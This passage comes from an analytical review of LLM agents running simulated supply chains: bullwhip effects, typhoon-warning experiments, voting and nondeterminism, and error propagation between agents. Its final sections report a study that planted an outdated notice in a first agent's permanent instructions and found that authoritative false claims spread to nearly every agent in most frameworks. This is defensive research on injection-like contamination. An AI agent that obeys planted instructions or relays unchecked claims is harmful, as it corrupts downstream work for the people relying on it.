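Long and colleagues trace bad runs to errors that human players also make, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting stock already on order. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found in a range of inventory experiments that the strength of such biases depends on the model. Agents can also make things worse by ordering in bursts. In *MANGO Arena*, they placed no order in up to 60% of decisions, even though there was no fixed charge per order to make larger, less frequent orders worthwhile.

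The prompt may be part of the reason agents neglect orders that haven't arrived yet. Several orders are usually on their way at once, but Long and colleagues' standard prompt lists only the last order and the last delivery, with an optional field for the rest of the pipeline. Without that field, an agent can't work out how much is still coming.

But agents also forget goods on order when the figure is in front of them. Wang and colleagues published one round of a game in which this happened. Customers have just bought 2 cases:

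| Agent | In stock | Owes its customer | Its supplier owes it | New order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 8 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Wholesaler | 0 | 36 | 160 | 60 |
| Distributor | 0 | 160 | 228 | 112 |
| Factory | 240 | 228 | 0 | 256 |

The wholesaler adds the 36 cases it owes to the 24 it expects to sell over the next two rounds, and gets 60. According to its prompt, goods on order should equal this total. It already has 160 cases on order, so it should order nothing, but it orders another 60.

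The distributor correctly subtracts what is already on its way, but it treats the order for 60 as a forecast and plans for another 60 in each of the next two rounds, so it passes on an order almost twice as large as the one it received. The factory then orders another 256 cases, although its stock already covers everything it owes and 180 more cases are on the way. Its recent shipments never exceeded 20 cases a round, the capacity limit in this game, so more beer would not have cleared the backlog any sooner.

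This round comes from an experiment on attitudes to risk. Some agents were told to avoid running out "at all costs" and to place larger orders early. Others were told to balance the cost of stock against the cost of backorders. A third group, which the paper calls risk-seeking, was told to pursue profit and keep stock low. The table shows the variance of factory orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand. With sharing, agents could see their supplier's stock, backlog and delivery time.

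| Instructions | No sharing | With sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid running out | 54,216 | 378 |
| Balance the costs | 109 | 6 |
| Pursue profit, keep stock low | 246 | 112 |

A multiple of 54,216 means that factory orders had a standard deviation of about 600 cases a round, while customers bought 4 on average. Sharing information greatly reduced this variation. Sharing was less reliable for the profit-seeking agents, whose retailer and wholesaler ordered more erratically with it than without it.

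The experiment shows less about attitudes to risk than it appears to. The cautious agents were following their prompt when they ordered too much, and they may have had no reason to stop. In the published round, each agent's score equals only its backlog, so the factory apparently paid nothing to hold its 240 cases, although the paper gives a holding cost of 0.50 a case. The paper also doesn't give the number of games behind each figure. The safest conclusion is that a few sentences about caution in a prompt can do great damage when all four agents follow them.

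### A typhoon warning

In these experiments the agents reacted to orders and shortages that had already occurred. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) examines how agents react to a danger that may never arrive. Its agents ran on much newer models, all set to low reasoning effort: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

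The supply chain consists of an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy between 0 and 8 cases a day. Every agent has this information, sees its own pipeline and aims to minimise the whole chain's cost. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% if the storm is heading for the port, or lowers it to 30% if the storm is turning away. These probabilities are accurate. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so once the warning is issued, only orders placed on days 11 and 12 can arrive before the port closes.

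A warning like this justifies only a small response. A closure delays about 12 cases, so a 50% chance of one means an expected shortage of 6. Joo and colleagues tested an ordering rule that keeps stock plus goods on order at a fixed level. Over 1,000 simulated runs, raising the importer's level by half the expected shortage saved about 1% of total cost. Raising the level at all four companies lost money for every increase they tried, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock from the importer just before the importer needed it.

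Without a typhoon, the newer models avoided the bullwhip effect. On average, orders varied less than customer demand at every company in all four agent chains. But steady orders were not enough to keep costs low. The chains' costs were 4% (Terra), 16% (Sol), 44% (Opus) and 77% (Sonnet) higher than those of the simple rule, mainly because the Opus and Sonnet chains held more stock.

The models' costs are also mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes a team cheaper. Opus and Terra reasoned before most of their replies, and each cost less than the other model from the same company. But Opus wrote almost three times as much reasoning as Terra and cost 38% more.

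Joo and colleagues measured the effect of the warnings by running each chain with and without them on the same 10 sequences of customer demand. The table shows how much the warnings added to cost in each of the four possible outcomes. The figures in the two middle columns, where the update pointed the wrong way, are derived from the averages in the paper. The ordering rule in the last row adds the full expected shortage to the importer's level.

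| Chain | Storm approaches, port closes (35%) | False alarm: storm approaches, port stays open (15%) | Missed warning: storm turns away, port closes (15%) | Storm turns away, port stays open (35%) | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +10 | +29 | −5 | +28 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +6 | +57 | +5 | +43 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +68 | +63 | +62 | +55 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +204 | +161 | +156 | +144 | +169 |
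| Ordering rule | −25 | +26 | −28 | +20 | −2 |

The rule saves money when the port closes and loses some when it stays open. The Opus and Sonnet chains lost money in all four cases, including the one where the warning was right, and their expected costs rose on all 10 demand sequences. The increases for Terra and Sol are small enough to be due to chance. Ten sequences are too few to detect small effects, and the experiment used only one prompt.

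All the models except Terra overreacted. When the update showed the storm approaching, the rule led the four companies to order a total of 14 extra cases between days 11 and 15. The Terra chain ordered 12.5 extra cases, Sol 25.7, Sonnet 33.1 and Opus 46.8. Single orders were often only slightly too high, and the agents' reasons sounded sensible. On day 11, a Sonnet retailer proposed a small buffer in case the port closed. But the four companies added to their orders day after day, including the two that don't receive goods directly through the port.

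Ordering late helps explain why Sonnet lost the most, even though Opus ordered more extra cases. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on the first two days, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. From day 16 to day 19, it ordered 31 more cases than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the other models ordered fewer than they did without one. Its wholesaler emptied the importer's stock, and the importer couldn't restock while the port was closed. The importer's backlog tripled, which accounts for 128 of the 204 that the warning added to cost when the storm approached and the port closed.

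Pipeline neglect probably contributed. Joo and colleagues estimated how much weight each agent gave to goods on order compared with goods in stock. Depending on the company, the weight was 69% to 90% for Terra, 52% to 84% for Opus and 47% to 80% for Sol, all above the 34% that Sterman found for people. For Sonnet it was at most 27%, and its retailers and factories ordered more when more goods were already on the way. Every agent could see its pipeline in the prompt, so missing information can't explain the neglect. With only four models, the link between neglect and losses may be a coincidence. Joo and colleagues suggest testing it with a prompt that adds stock and pipeline together for the agent.

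## How small differences in decisions grow along a supply chain

A team of agents can play the same game twice, with the same customers, prompts and starting stock, and end up with very different costs. Long and colleagues had three models each play a 25-week Beer Game 30 times under the same conditions.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
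| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Small Qwen model | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

Each model's worst run cost about twice its average. (The paper's text puts the coefficient of variation at 26% to 45%, which leaves out Llama 4 Maverick's 52%.) With 30 runs each, the difference in spread between GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick could easily be due to chance, but the Qwen model is probably steadier than both.

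A team can have high costs and still perform consistently from one game to the next. GPT-4o mini's mean cost over 20 weeks was 7,093, among the highest in the study, but its coefficient of variation was only 13%, the lowest of any model that played without help.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares how much orders vary from week to week within a single run. To measure reliability, Long and colleagues instead fix the week and compare the runs. If the factory orders 8 cases in week 15 of one run and 30 in week 15 of another, the variance across runs reflects that disagreement. They define two ratios:

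tier ratio = variance across runs of one player's orders in a given week ÷ the same variance for the player one step closer to the customer

week ratio = variance across runs of a player's orders next week ÷ the same variance this week

Agent bullwhip occurs when these ratios exceed 1, meaning that orders vary more between runs further up the chain or later in the game. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 5, 8, 8 and 11. Both average 8, but the variances are 0.5 and 4.5, which gives a tier ratio of 9. The ratios have to start with the wholesaler because customers buy the same amounts in every run, so the retailer's ratio would divide by zero.

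The two kinds of bullwhip can occur separately. If every player in a chain followed the forgetful retailer's rule from the earlier example, the chain would have a strong ordinary bullwhip but no agent bullwhip, because a fixed rule gives the same orders in every run. Agents that order 6 cases every week in one run and 10 every week in the next would have no ordinary bullwhip, even though their orders differ between runs.

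In the 30 runs with the Qwen model, the retailer's orders differed only slightly between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed the most. The distributor's orders also differed more as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues show this pattern clearly in box plots but don't report the ratios, so its strength is uncertain.

Rising costs are another sign that teams perform much worse late in the game. GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 2,142 in the 20-week games and 3,927 in the 25-week ones. If the two sets of games are otherwise comparable, the last five weeks cost about 357 each, compared with 107 a week over the first 20. The weekly cost also more than tripled for Llama 4 Maverick and the Qwen model.

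### Separating the customers from the agents

In a real supply chain, customers don't buy the same amounts every time, so orders vary for two reasons. Long and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance, a standard result in probability:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand paths + average variance of orders within each demand path

A demand path is a full sequence of customer purchases. For example, there might be two equally likely paths, a quiet one in which the factory orders an average of 4 cases in a given week and a busy one in which it orders an average of 12. The variance of these two averages is 16, which is the demand part of the total variance in the factory's orders. If orders also have a variance of 9 between runs with the same path, that is the decision part, and the total is 25. The paper calls growth of the decision part up the chain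 the decision bullwhip.

Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week in every run, to isolate the effect of the agents' decisions. The chain started in balance, so each agent only had to order 4 cases a week. Their orders still differed between runs, modestly for the retailer and more so further up the chain and later in the game.

This experiment removes the jump in demand from 4 cases to 8, which might have thrown the agents off balance in the first 30 runs. The paper describes the experiment as removing demand as a source of variation, but the first 30 runs had already done that, since they all used the same demand path. The new result shows that the agents don't need a shock to start disagreeing, which is a stronger finding than the paper's description suggests.

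### A model of how noise travels

Long and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model of the chain. They don't claim that language models order this way. The purpose is to see what happens to a little randomness when every player follows a sensible rule. Each week, each player calculates:

forecast = λ × last order received + (1 − λ) × last forecast

target = θ × forecast + ε

order = target − (stock + goods on order − backorders)

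Here λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to the latest order when updating the forecast. θ (theta) is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, usually the delivery time plus one. ε (epsilon) is the decision noise, which averages zero and has variance σ² (sigma squared).

Once a player has ordered, its stock and goods on order, less any backorders, exactly equal its target. Then its customer takes some cases. Next week, the player has to replace those cases and add any rise in the target:

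next order = cases the customer ordered + θ × change in forecast + change in ε

Suppose a customer orders one case more than the forecast, just once. The player orders one extra case to replace it. The player also raises its forecast by λ, which raises its target by θλ, so it orders 1 + θλ extra cases in total. Over the following weeks, as the forecast falls back to its old level, the player cuts its orders by a total of θλ cases.

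With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, the player orders 1.6 extra cases, then 0.12 fewer than usual, then 0.096 fewer and so on. The changes add up to the one case that the customer took. Variance, however, depends on the squares of these changes, so the cuts don't cancel the increase. If incoming orders vary independently from week to week, each player multiplies their variance by

1.6² + 0.12² + 0.096² + … = 2.6

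The general formula for this multiplier, called the gain, is

G = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

The gain exceeds 1 whenever θ and λ are above zero. A player's own noise adds 2σ² to the variance of its orders, because a player that sets its target one case too high orders one case too many this week and one too few next week.

Putting these together gives the main theorem. Number the players (or tiers) from the retailer, k = 1, to the factory, k = 4, and let σ₁², σ₂² and so on be the variances of their noise. With customer demand fixed, the variance of player k's orders across runs is

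V(k) ≥ 2 × (σₖ² + G σₖ₋₁² + G² σₖ₋₂² + … + Gᵏ⁻¹ σ₁²)

Each player's noise variance is doubled, then grows by a factor of at least G at every step up the chain. If the players differ in θ and λ, the formula uses the smallest value of each. The table gives the result for four equally noisy players with θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, in multiples of one player's noise variance.

| Player | From its own noise | From players closer to the customer | Total, at least |
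| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Distributor | 2 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| Factory | 2 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

The factory's order variance is at least about 56 times one agent's noise variance, and nearly two thirds of it starts with the retailer. If each agent's target is typically off by one case, the factory's orders will typically be off by at least about seven and a half cases. The variance bound is fairly tight in this example, since an exact calculation gives about 65 times the noise variance.

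The factory's multiple depends heavily on λ. It is at least 21 when λ is 0.1 and at least 800 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0, nobody updates the forecast, and the multiple is only 8 because each player's noise passes up the chain without growing.

Sharing information would greatly reduce the decision part in Long and colleagues' model. As they write, it would not eliminate that part and would mainly reduce the demand part. If every player forecasts from what customers buy rather than from the orders it receives, a noisy order no longer affects anyone's forecast, and the same equations give a multiple of 8 for the factory instead of at least 56.

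### What the model leaves out

Players in the model can order negative amounts, as if returning beer, but in the game a player with too much stock can only order nothing and wait. The game's rule limits how far orders can fall but also keeps the surplus in the chain for longer, so it's hard to say in general whether it makes the runs more similar or more different.

The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent between agents and between weeks. Four agents running on the same language model may misread the same kind of situation in the same direction, and the combined effect on the factory could be larger or smaller than the formula gives. An agent may also repeat the same misreading for a whole run. If it sets its target one case too high every week, it orders the extra case only once, when it first raises the target, and that case stays in stock.

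The theorem also assumes that players close any gap between target and stock within a week, but Sterman's players corrected only about a quarter of a shortfall each week. Joo and colleagues estimate that agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 13% to 28% of a gap each day, and those on Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 6% to 8%. In calm weather, the chains run by all four had ordinary bullwhip ratios below 1 on average. The gain in the linear model can never fall below 1, so these newer agents don't order the way the theorem assumes.

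Unlike many agents, the model's players count every case on order. The theorem is more worrying in one respect as a result, because it shows that noise can grow even without pipeline neglect. But the model therefore leaves out pipeline neglect, which is probably the main reason runs drift apart over time. Long and colleagues prove that, in their model, the disagreement between runs never shrinks from one week to the next. However, it soon stops growing. In the worked example, the factory's variance is within 1% of its final level after five weeks, whereas real agents' runs kept diverging for much longer.

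The careful and forgetful retailers from the earlier example show the difference. Customers buy 4 cases every week, the wholesaler always ships in full, and without a mistake both retailers would keep ordering 4 cases a week. In week 1, each orders 5 cases by mistake and then follows its usual rule.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful retailer's order | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
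| Forgetful retailer's order | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The careful retailer sees the extra case on its way, orders one fewer the next week and is back to normal. The forgetful retailer notices the extra case only when it arrives in week 4. It then cuts its orders for three weeks, because the first cut takes three weeks to show up in its stock. That leaves it short, so it orders too much, and each swing is larger than the last. By week 18 the one-case slip has grown into a seven-case error, even though customer demand is steady and only one player is making mistakes.

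### Why a hundred votes did not help

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers by sampling it repeatedly for every order and using the most common answer. Neither 10 nor 100 samples per order made the runs noticeably more alike, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the fault lies in the agents' policy, meaning how an agent turns a situation into an order, rather than in incidental randomness. An agent that overreacts to backlogs or forgets goods already on order will do so in sample after sample, so voting across samples doesn't correct the mistake.

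This can't be the whole explanation, because a consistent mistake would make the runs alike. Li and Long (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that voting converges exponentially fast on the model's most common answer as samples are added, whether that answer is right or wrong. (Jiangxuan Long is not the Carol Long of the Beer Game study.) When they took nine samples per problem from GPT-4.1 mini, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

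Suppose the right order is 8 cases, and an agent orders 8 with a probability of 40% and 20 with a probability of 60%. A majority vote over 100 samples would choose 8 only about 2% of the time. Voting would therefore make this agent worse but far more predictable, which is roughly how GPT-4o mini behaved even without voting. So a bad policy can explain why costs stayed high, but it doesn't by itself explain why the runs still differed.

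One possibility is that no single answer dominates. An order can be any whole number, and a model might spread its answers over 8, 9, 10 and 12 cases with similar probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, show how many samples a vote then needs. They study the case in which the most common answer is the correct one, but the argument works for any most common answer. If it leads the runner-up by a probability of Δ (delta), a vote picks it with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the number of samples is at least

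2 × ln(1/δ) ÷ Δ²

Taking 100 samples guarantees 95% reliability only if the lead is at least 24 or 25 percentage points. With a lead of 5 points, the guarantee requires about 2,400 samples. This is a worst-case figure and fewer would often be enough, but with only 100 samples, chance could plausibly determine the winner.

The result for the median makes this less convincing, because a median can be stable even when no single answer dominates. If the samples formed something like a bell curve, the median of 100 samples would have less than 2% of the variance of a single sample. The median would stay erratic only if the answers fell into two separate groups of about equal size, such as ordering nothing and ordering 20. That could happen in some situations, but it would be surprising if it happened in most.

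The linear model doesn't explain the box plots either. Long and colleagues argue that any remaining noise still travels up the chain unless voting brings it very close to zero. But in their model, the variance of orders is proportional to the variance of the noise. If voting cut the noise variance to 2% of its old value, the factory's multiple in the worked example would fall from about 56 to about 1, and the box plots should have shown a large improvement.

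A more promising explanation is that voting makes disagreements rarer but not smaller, and the chain then magnifies the few that remain. Agents order whole cases, so votes that differ must differ by at least one case. A 25-week game with four agents involves 100 votes. If each had a 1% chance of coming out differently, 63% of runs would contain at least one difference, and one case was enough to throw the forgetful retailer into growing swings. Blaming the policy, as the paper does, may therefore be right in the sense that the policy magnifies the differences between runs, although randomness creates them.

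### Evidence from other agent systems

Some evidence from software agents suggests that small differences can remain despite strict attempts to remove randomness. A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs first differed within the first 1% of their length. For one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at the default temperature and the 56th at zero, and even at zero the runs developed different strategies.

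Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. On their own hardware, they removed all randomness, so repeated runs were identical to the last character. Then they changed the wording or formatting of the question without changing its meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed too. When the agents judged without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to these changes. Discussion therefore seems to have magnified initial differences.

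They also ran committees through commercial services at a temperature of zero. In one scenario, the distance between supposedly identical runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all agents used the same model without assigned roles, and about fivefold when the agents used different models. Letting agents remember only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where they tried it.

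Not every difference grows. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested small changes to a model's internal state while it was writing. The changes altered the text within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 attempts where the two likeliest tokens were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 where one token was clearly the likeliest. The study then followed 15 of the altered committee runs to the end. The text stayed different in all of them, but only four led to a change in preferences or in the decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Because these 15 runs were a selection, the proportions can't be used to estimate how often a difference spreads in general.

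The committee results may not carry over to supply chains, and they don't prove that magnified one-case differences made voting ineffective in the Beer Game. Long and colleagues could test this with data they probably have. If the 100 samples for a given order rarely produce a near-tie, the lack of a dominant answer doesn't explain why voting failed. If runs with voting are identical for the first few weeks and then diverge, magnification is the likely cause. They later found that retraining the model reduces the spread, but this doesn't identify the cause, because retraining may change both how often the samples disagree and how strongly the agents react to a disagreement.

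### MANGO Arena

*MANGO Arena* gives the clearest numbers on how far identical games can diverge. Sara Amar of Bowling Green State University adapted it from a classroom game about running a factory and released it in November 2026. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Customers buy 9 to 15 units each period, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive.

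The rules differ from the Beer Game's. A company that can't fill an order loses the sale instead of owing the goods, and one that fills less than 90% of its customer's orders is disqualified. No company may order more than 60 units at once or spend more cash than it has. The agents can post short public messages, and each tries to maximise its own company's cash and stock rather than the whole chain's.

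Amar tested three small reasoning models against two scripted policies. The pass-through policy orders exactly what the customer ordered. The base-stock policy, a textbook rule, orders enough to bring stock plus goods on order up to a target based on a smoothed forecast. Each model and policy played three fixed sequences of customer demand, once normally and once with a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. The table gives the variance over time of each company's orders (production, for the supplier) as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, averaged over the three sequences.

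| Ordering | Retailer | Supplier | Retailer, with fire | Supplier, with fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

All three models amplified demand much more than the pass-through policy did. Only DeepSeek amplified it more than the base-stock policy at every company. The models still filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but their chains earned less than the scripted ones in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

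Amar attributes most of the amplification to ordering in batches. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders average 10.5, close to what customers buy, but their standard deviation is 9.5. The agents' written reasons suggest that they counted goods on order. They let their stock run down while it seemed sufficient and then reordered in bulk. So an agent can cause large swings even when it accounts for goods on order. Batching doesn't explain all of the amplification, though. Luna skipped ordering more often than the other two models, yet its supplier had the smallest swings of the three when there was no fire.

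In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order for zero units and a broken rule. These technical faults made the agents look erratic and prone to breaking rules, and sent a false signal to the rest of the chain. Most of DeepSeek's failures occurred because its answer hit a length limit, and Luna's occurred because the service refused requests when too many arrived at once. In a second round with higher limits, seven DeepSeek requests still failed because the model used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without giving an answer. Amar now counts failed requests separately.

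Fixing these faults didn't make the results repeatable. In the games with the fire, Luna had no failed requests in either round, so any difference between the two rounds should come only from randomness in the model's answers.

| Demand sequence | Retailer, first run | Retailer, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
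| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio changed by at most about a third between runs, while the supplier's changed by a factor of 3 to 17. This matches the pattern Long and colleagues describe, although the models and rules were different. Three pairs of short games are a small sample, however.

Randomness on this scale can reverse the conclusion a researcher would draw from a single round. In the first round, the swings in Luna's factory orders barely changed with the fire, from 63.6 to 59.5, although failed requests had affected some of the games without a fire. In the second, the fire appeared to multiply them by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4. In both rounds, however, DeepSeek amplified demand more than the base-stock policy did at every company. GLM played only one round, so nobody has checked whether its results would hold in another.

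In their typhoon experiment, Joo and colleagues reduced this problem by reusing an agent's recorded answer whenever it faced exactly the same prompt in two scenarios. The scenarios therefore stayed identical until a warning or notice made the prompts differ. This makes the effect of a warning easier to see, but it hides any disagreement that repeated runs would reveal. They sampled each decision only once, so it is still unknown whether their models would order the same way twice.

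## How a wrong statement spreads from agent to agent

Agents that analyse data, write software or answer questions pass each other statements instead of orders. How far a false statement spreads depends heavily on where it enters and how readily the other agents accept it.

### The life of a seed error

Reid and colleagues describe an invented manufacturer whose purchasing, planning and logistics agents all act on a demand figure misread from a chart as 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The factory plan, purchase orders and truck bookings then all match, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Only an agent that goes back to the chart can find it, and correcting it by then means cancelling orders as well as changing a number.

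An agent can rely on a false claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. The logistics agent may never mention 105,000 units, but its truck bookings depend on that figure. An agent that mentions a claim only to reject it hasn't adopted it.

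They also distinguish factual errors, which contradict the correct answer, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the agent's own evidence or have no support in it. Misreading the chart is an error of both kinds. If the chart contained a misprint, an agent that copied it correctly would make a factual error while staying faithful to its evidence. A check that compares each message with its sources would miss that error.

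Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct over time. In their test, agents produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4, and 3.9 before one at step 6. This shows that a later correction leaves more work to redo, which is almost true by definition. It doesn't show that agents resist later corrections more, because the measure only covers work done before the correction.

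### What ten handoffs do to reliability

If each of ten handoffs goes right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A check after each handoff that catches four errors in five cuts the error rate per handoff from 2% to 0.4%, which raises the chance that all ten go right to 0.996¹⁰, or about 96%.

| Handoffs | No checks | Checks catch four errors in five |
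| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |

Fifty handoffs with the checks are as reliable as ten without them. But this calculation assumes that the checks never reject a correct statement and that errors are independent.

Dependence between the agents' own errors can help. If all ten agents make errors on the same 2% of tasks and no others, 98% of runs contain no error. But a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, as it may if both run on the same model, catches fewer errors. If it catches only one in five, the chance of a clean run falls from 96% to 85%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) allows for this correlation in the limits it proves on how far requiring a second approval before an action suppresses errors.

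The calculation also treats every error as permanent. If each later agent has a 20% chance of correcting a false statement it receives, ten handoffs that are each 98% accurate end with a correct statement about 92% of the time, compared with 82% without correction. Studies of real agent teams need to measure both the error rate and the correction rate, because a team that makes few errors but never corrects them can do worse than one that makes more errors but usually corrects them.

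### Where errors enter and go unchecked

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types, in a taxonomy called MAST, and provides labelled records of runs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts how often each group of failures occurs in 1,642 of these records, from seven software frameworks and five models.

| Group | Failure types | Share of runs |
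| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 53.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | 55.2% |

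Three quarters of the runs contain at least one failure. Verification failures are the most worrying for error spread, because in more than half of the runs the agents stopped early or failed to check their work properly. However, each label applies to a whole run, so it doesn't show which agent first went wrong or whether the failure spoiled the result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may no longer describe current systems, but the 14 failure types are probably still a useful checklist.

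He used 1,012 of the records to estimate the reliability of a single brief, the instructions one agent gives another. The method assumes that every brief has the same independent chance of going off target, and it allows each framework its own baseline failure rate. He estimates that 93.9% of briefs go as intended. At that rate, ten briefs in a row would all succeed 53% of the time.

This may be too pessimistic. A run that has already gone wrong tends to loop and so produces more handoffs, which makes the handoffs look like the cause of the failure. Most of the evidence that failures increase with the number of handoffs comes from one framework, Magentic. In three of the five frameworks sampled, the number of handoffs barely varies, so they provide little evidence either way.

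### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as an infection. In each round, an agent that believes the claim drops it with probability δ (delta), the recovery rate. An agent that doesn't believe the claim adopts it with probability β (beta), the transmission rate, for each believer whose output it reads. If it reads m believers, its chance of adopting the claim is

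1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

With β = 0.37, one believer convinces an agent 37% of the time, and three together convince it 75% of the time. The model treats each exposure as an independent attempt, although in practice an agent may take a second agent's repetition of a claim as confirmation.

When few agents believe the claim, it tends to grow if

β × ρ(A) > δ

A is the matrix that records which agents read which. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which exposures multiply each round in the long run. In a mesh of four agents, each agent that believes the wrong statement exposes the three others, so ρ(A) = 3.

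Suppose one of the four agents starts out believing a false claim, and β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to meshes. After one round, the first agent has a 97.5% chance of still believing the claim, and each of the others has a 37% chance of believing it. The expected number of believers is therefore 0.975 + 3 × 0.37, or about 2.1.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
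| Expected believers, out of four | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Growth slows because the believers run out of agents to convince. In this mesh, no recovery rate could prevent the early growth, since δ would have to be at least β × ρ(A), which is 1.11, and a probability can't exceed 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the expected number of believers falls from 1 to 0.9 after one round and keeps shrinking.

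The condition for growth is little help in assessing a one-way chain. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, directly or through others, so exposures end with the last agent, ρ(A) = 0, and the condition can never hold. But an error can ruin a pipeline just by reaching the end, without multiplying. If each of four agents acts once and β = 0.92, a false figure from the first agent reaches the fourth 78% of the time.

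### Planting an error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's permanent instructions, then tracked how many agents relied on it in six popular frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, even in some teams with a dedicated reviewer or tester.

| Topology | β | δ | Agents with the error at the end |
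| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The claim reaches almost every agent in the mesh, despite the mesh having the lowest transmission rate, because each agent receives it from several others. The fitted curves typically miss the data by three to seven percentage points. This close fit is weak evidence for the model, though, because the curves just rise and flatten, and the model has two adjustable values for each topology.

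I would expect β to be similar everywhere if it measured only how gullible the agents are, as Xie and colleagues intend.

It varies by a factor of 2.5 between topologies, so it must also reflect the frameworks or the way they route messages. The recovery rates are close to zero partly because the experimental design kept the notice in the first agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow.

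Errors inserted through ordinary messages had much less effect. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in such a message, it contaminated at most about 12% of final results in all but one combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, where 47% of the results on mathematics problems contained the error. False claims made to sound authoritative reached the final results far more often.

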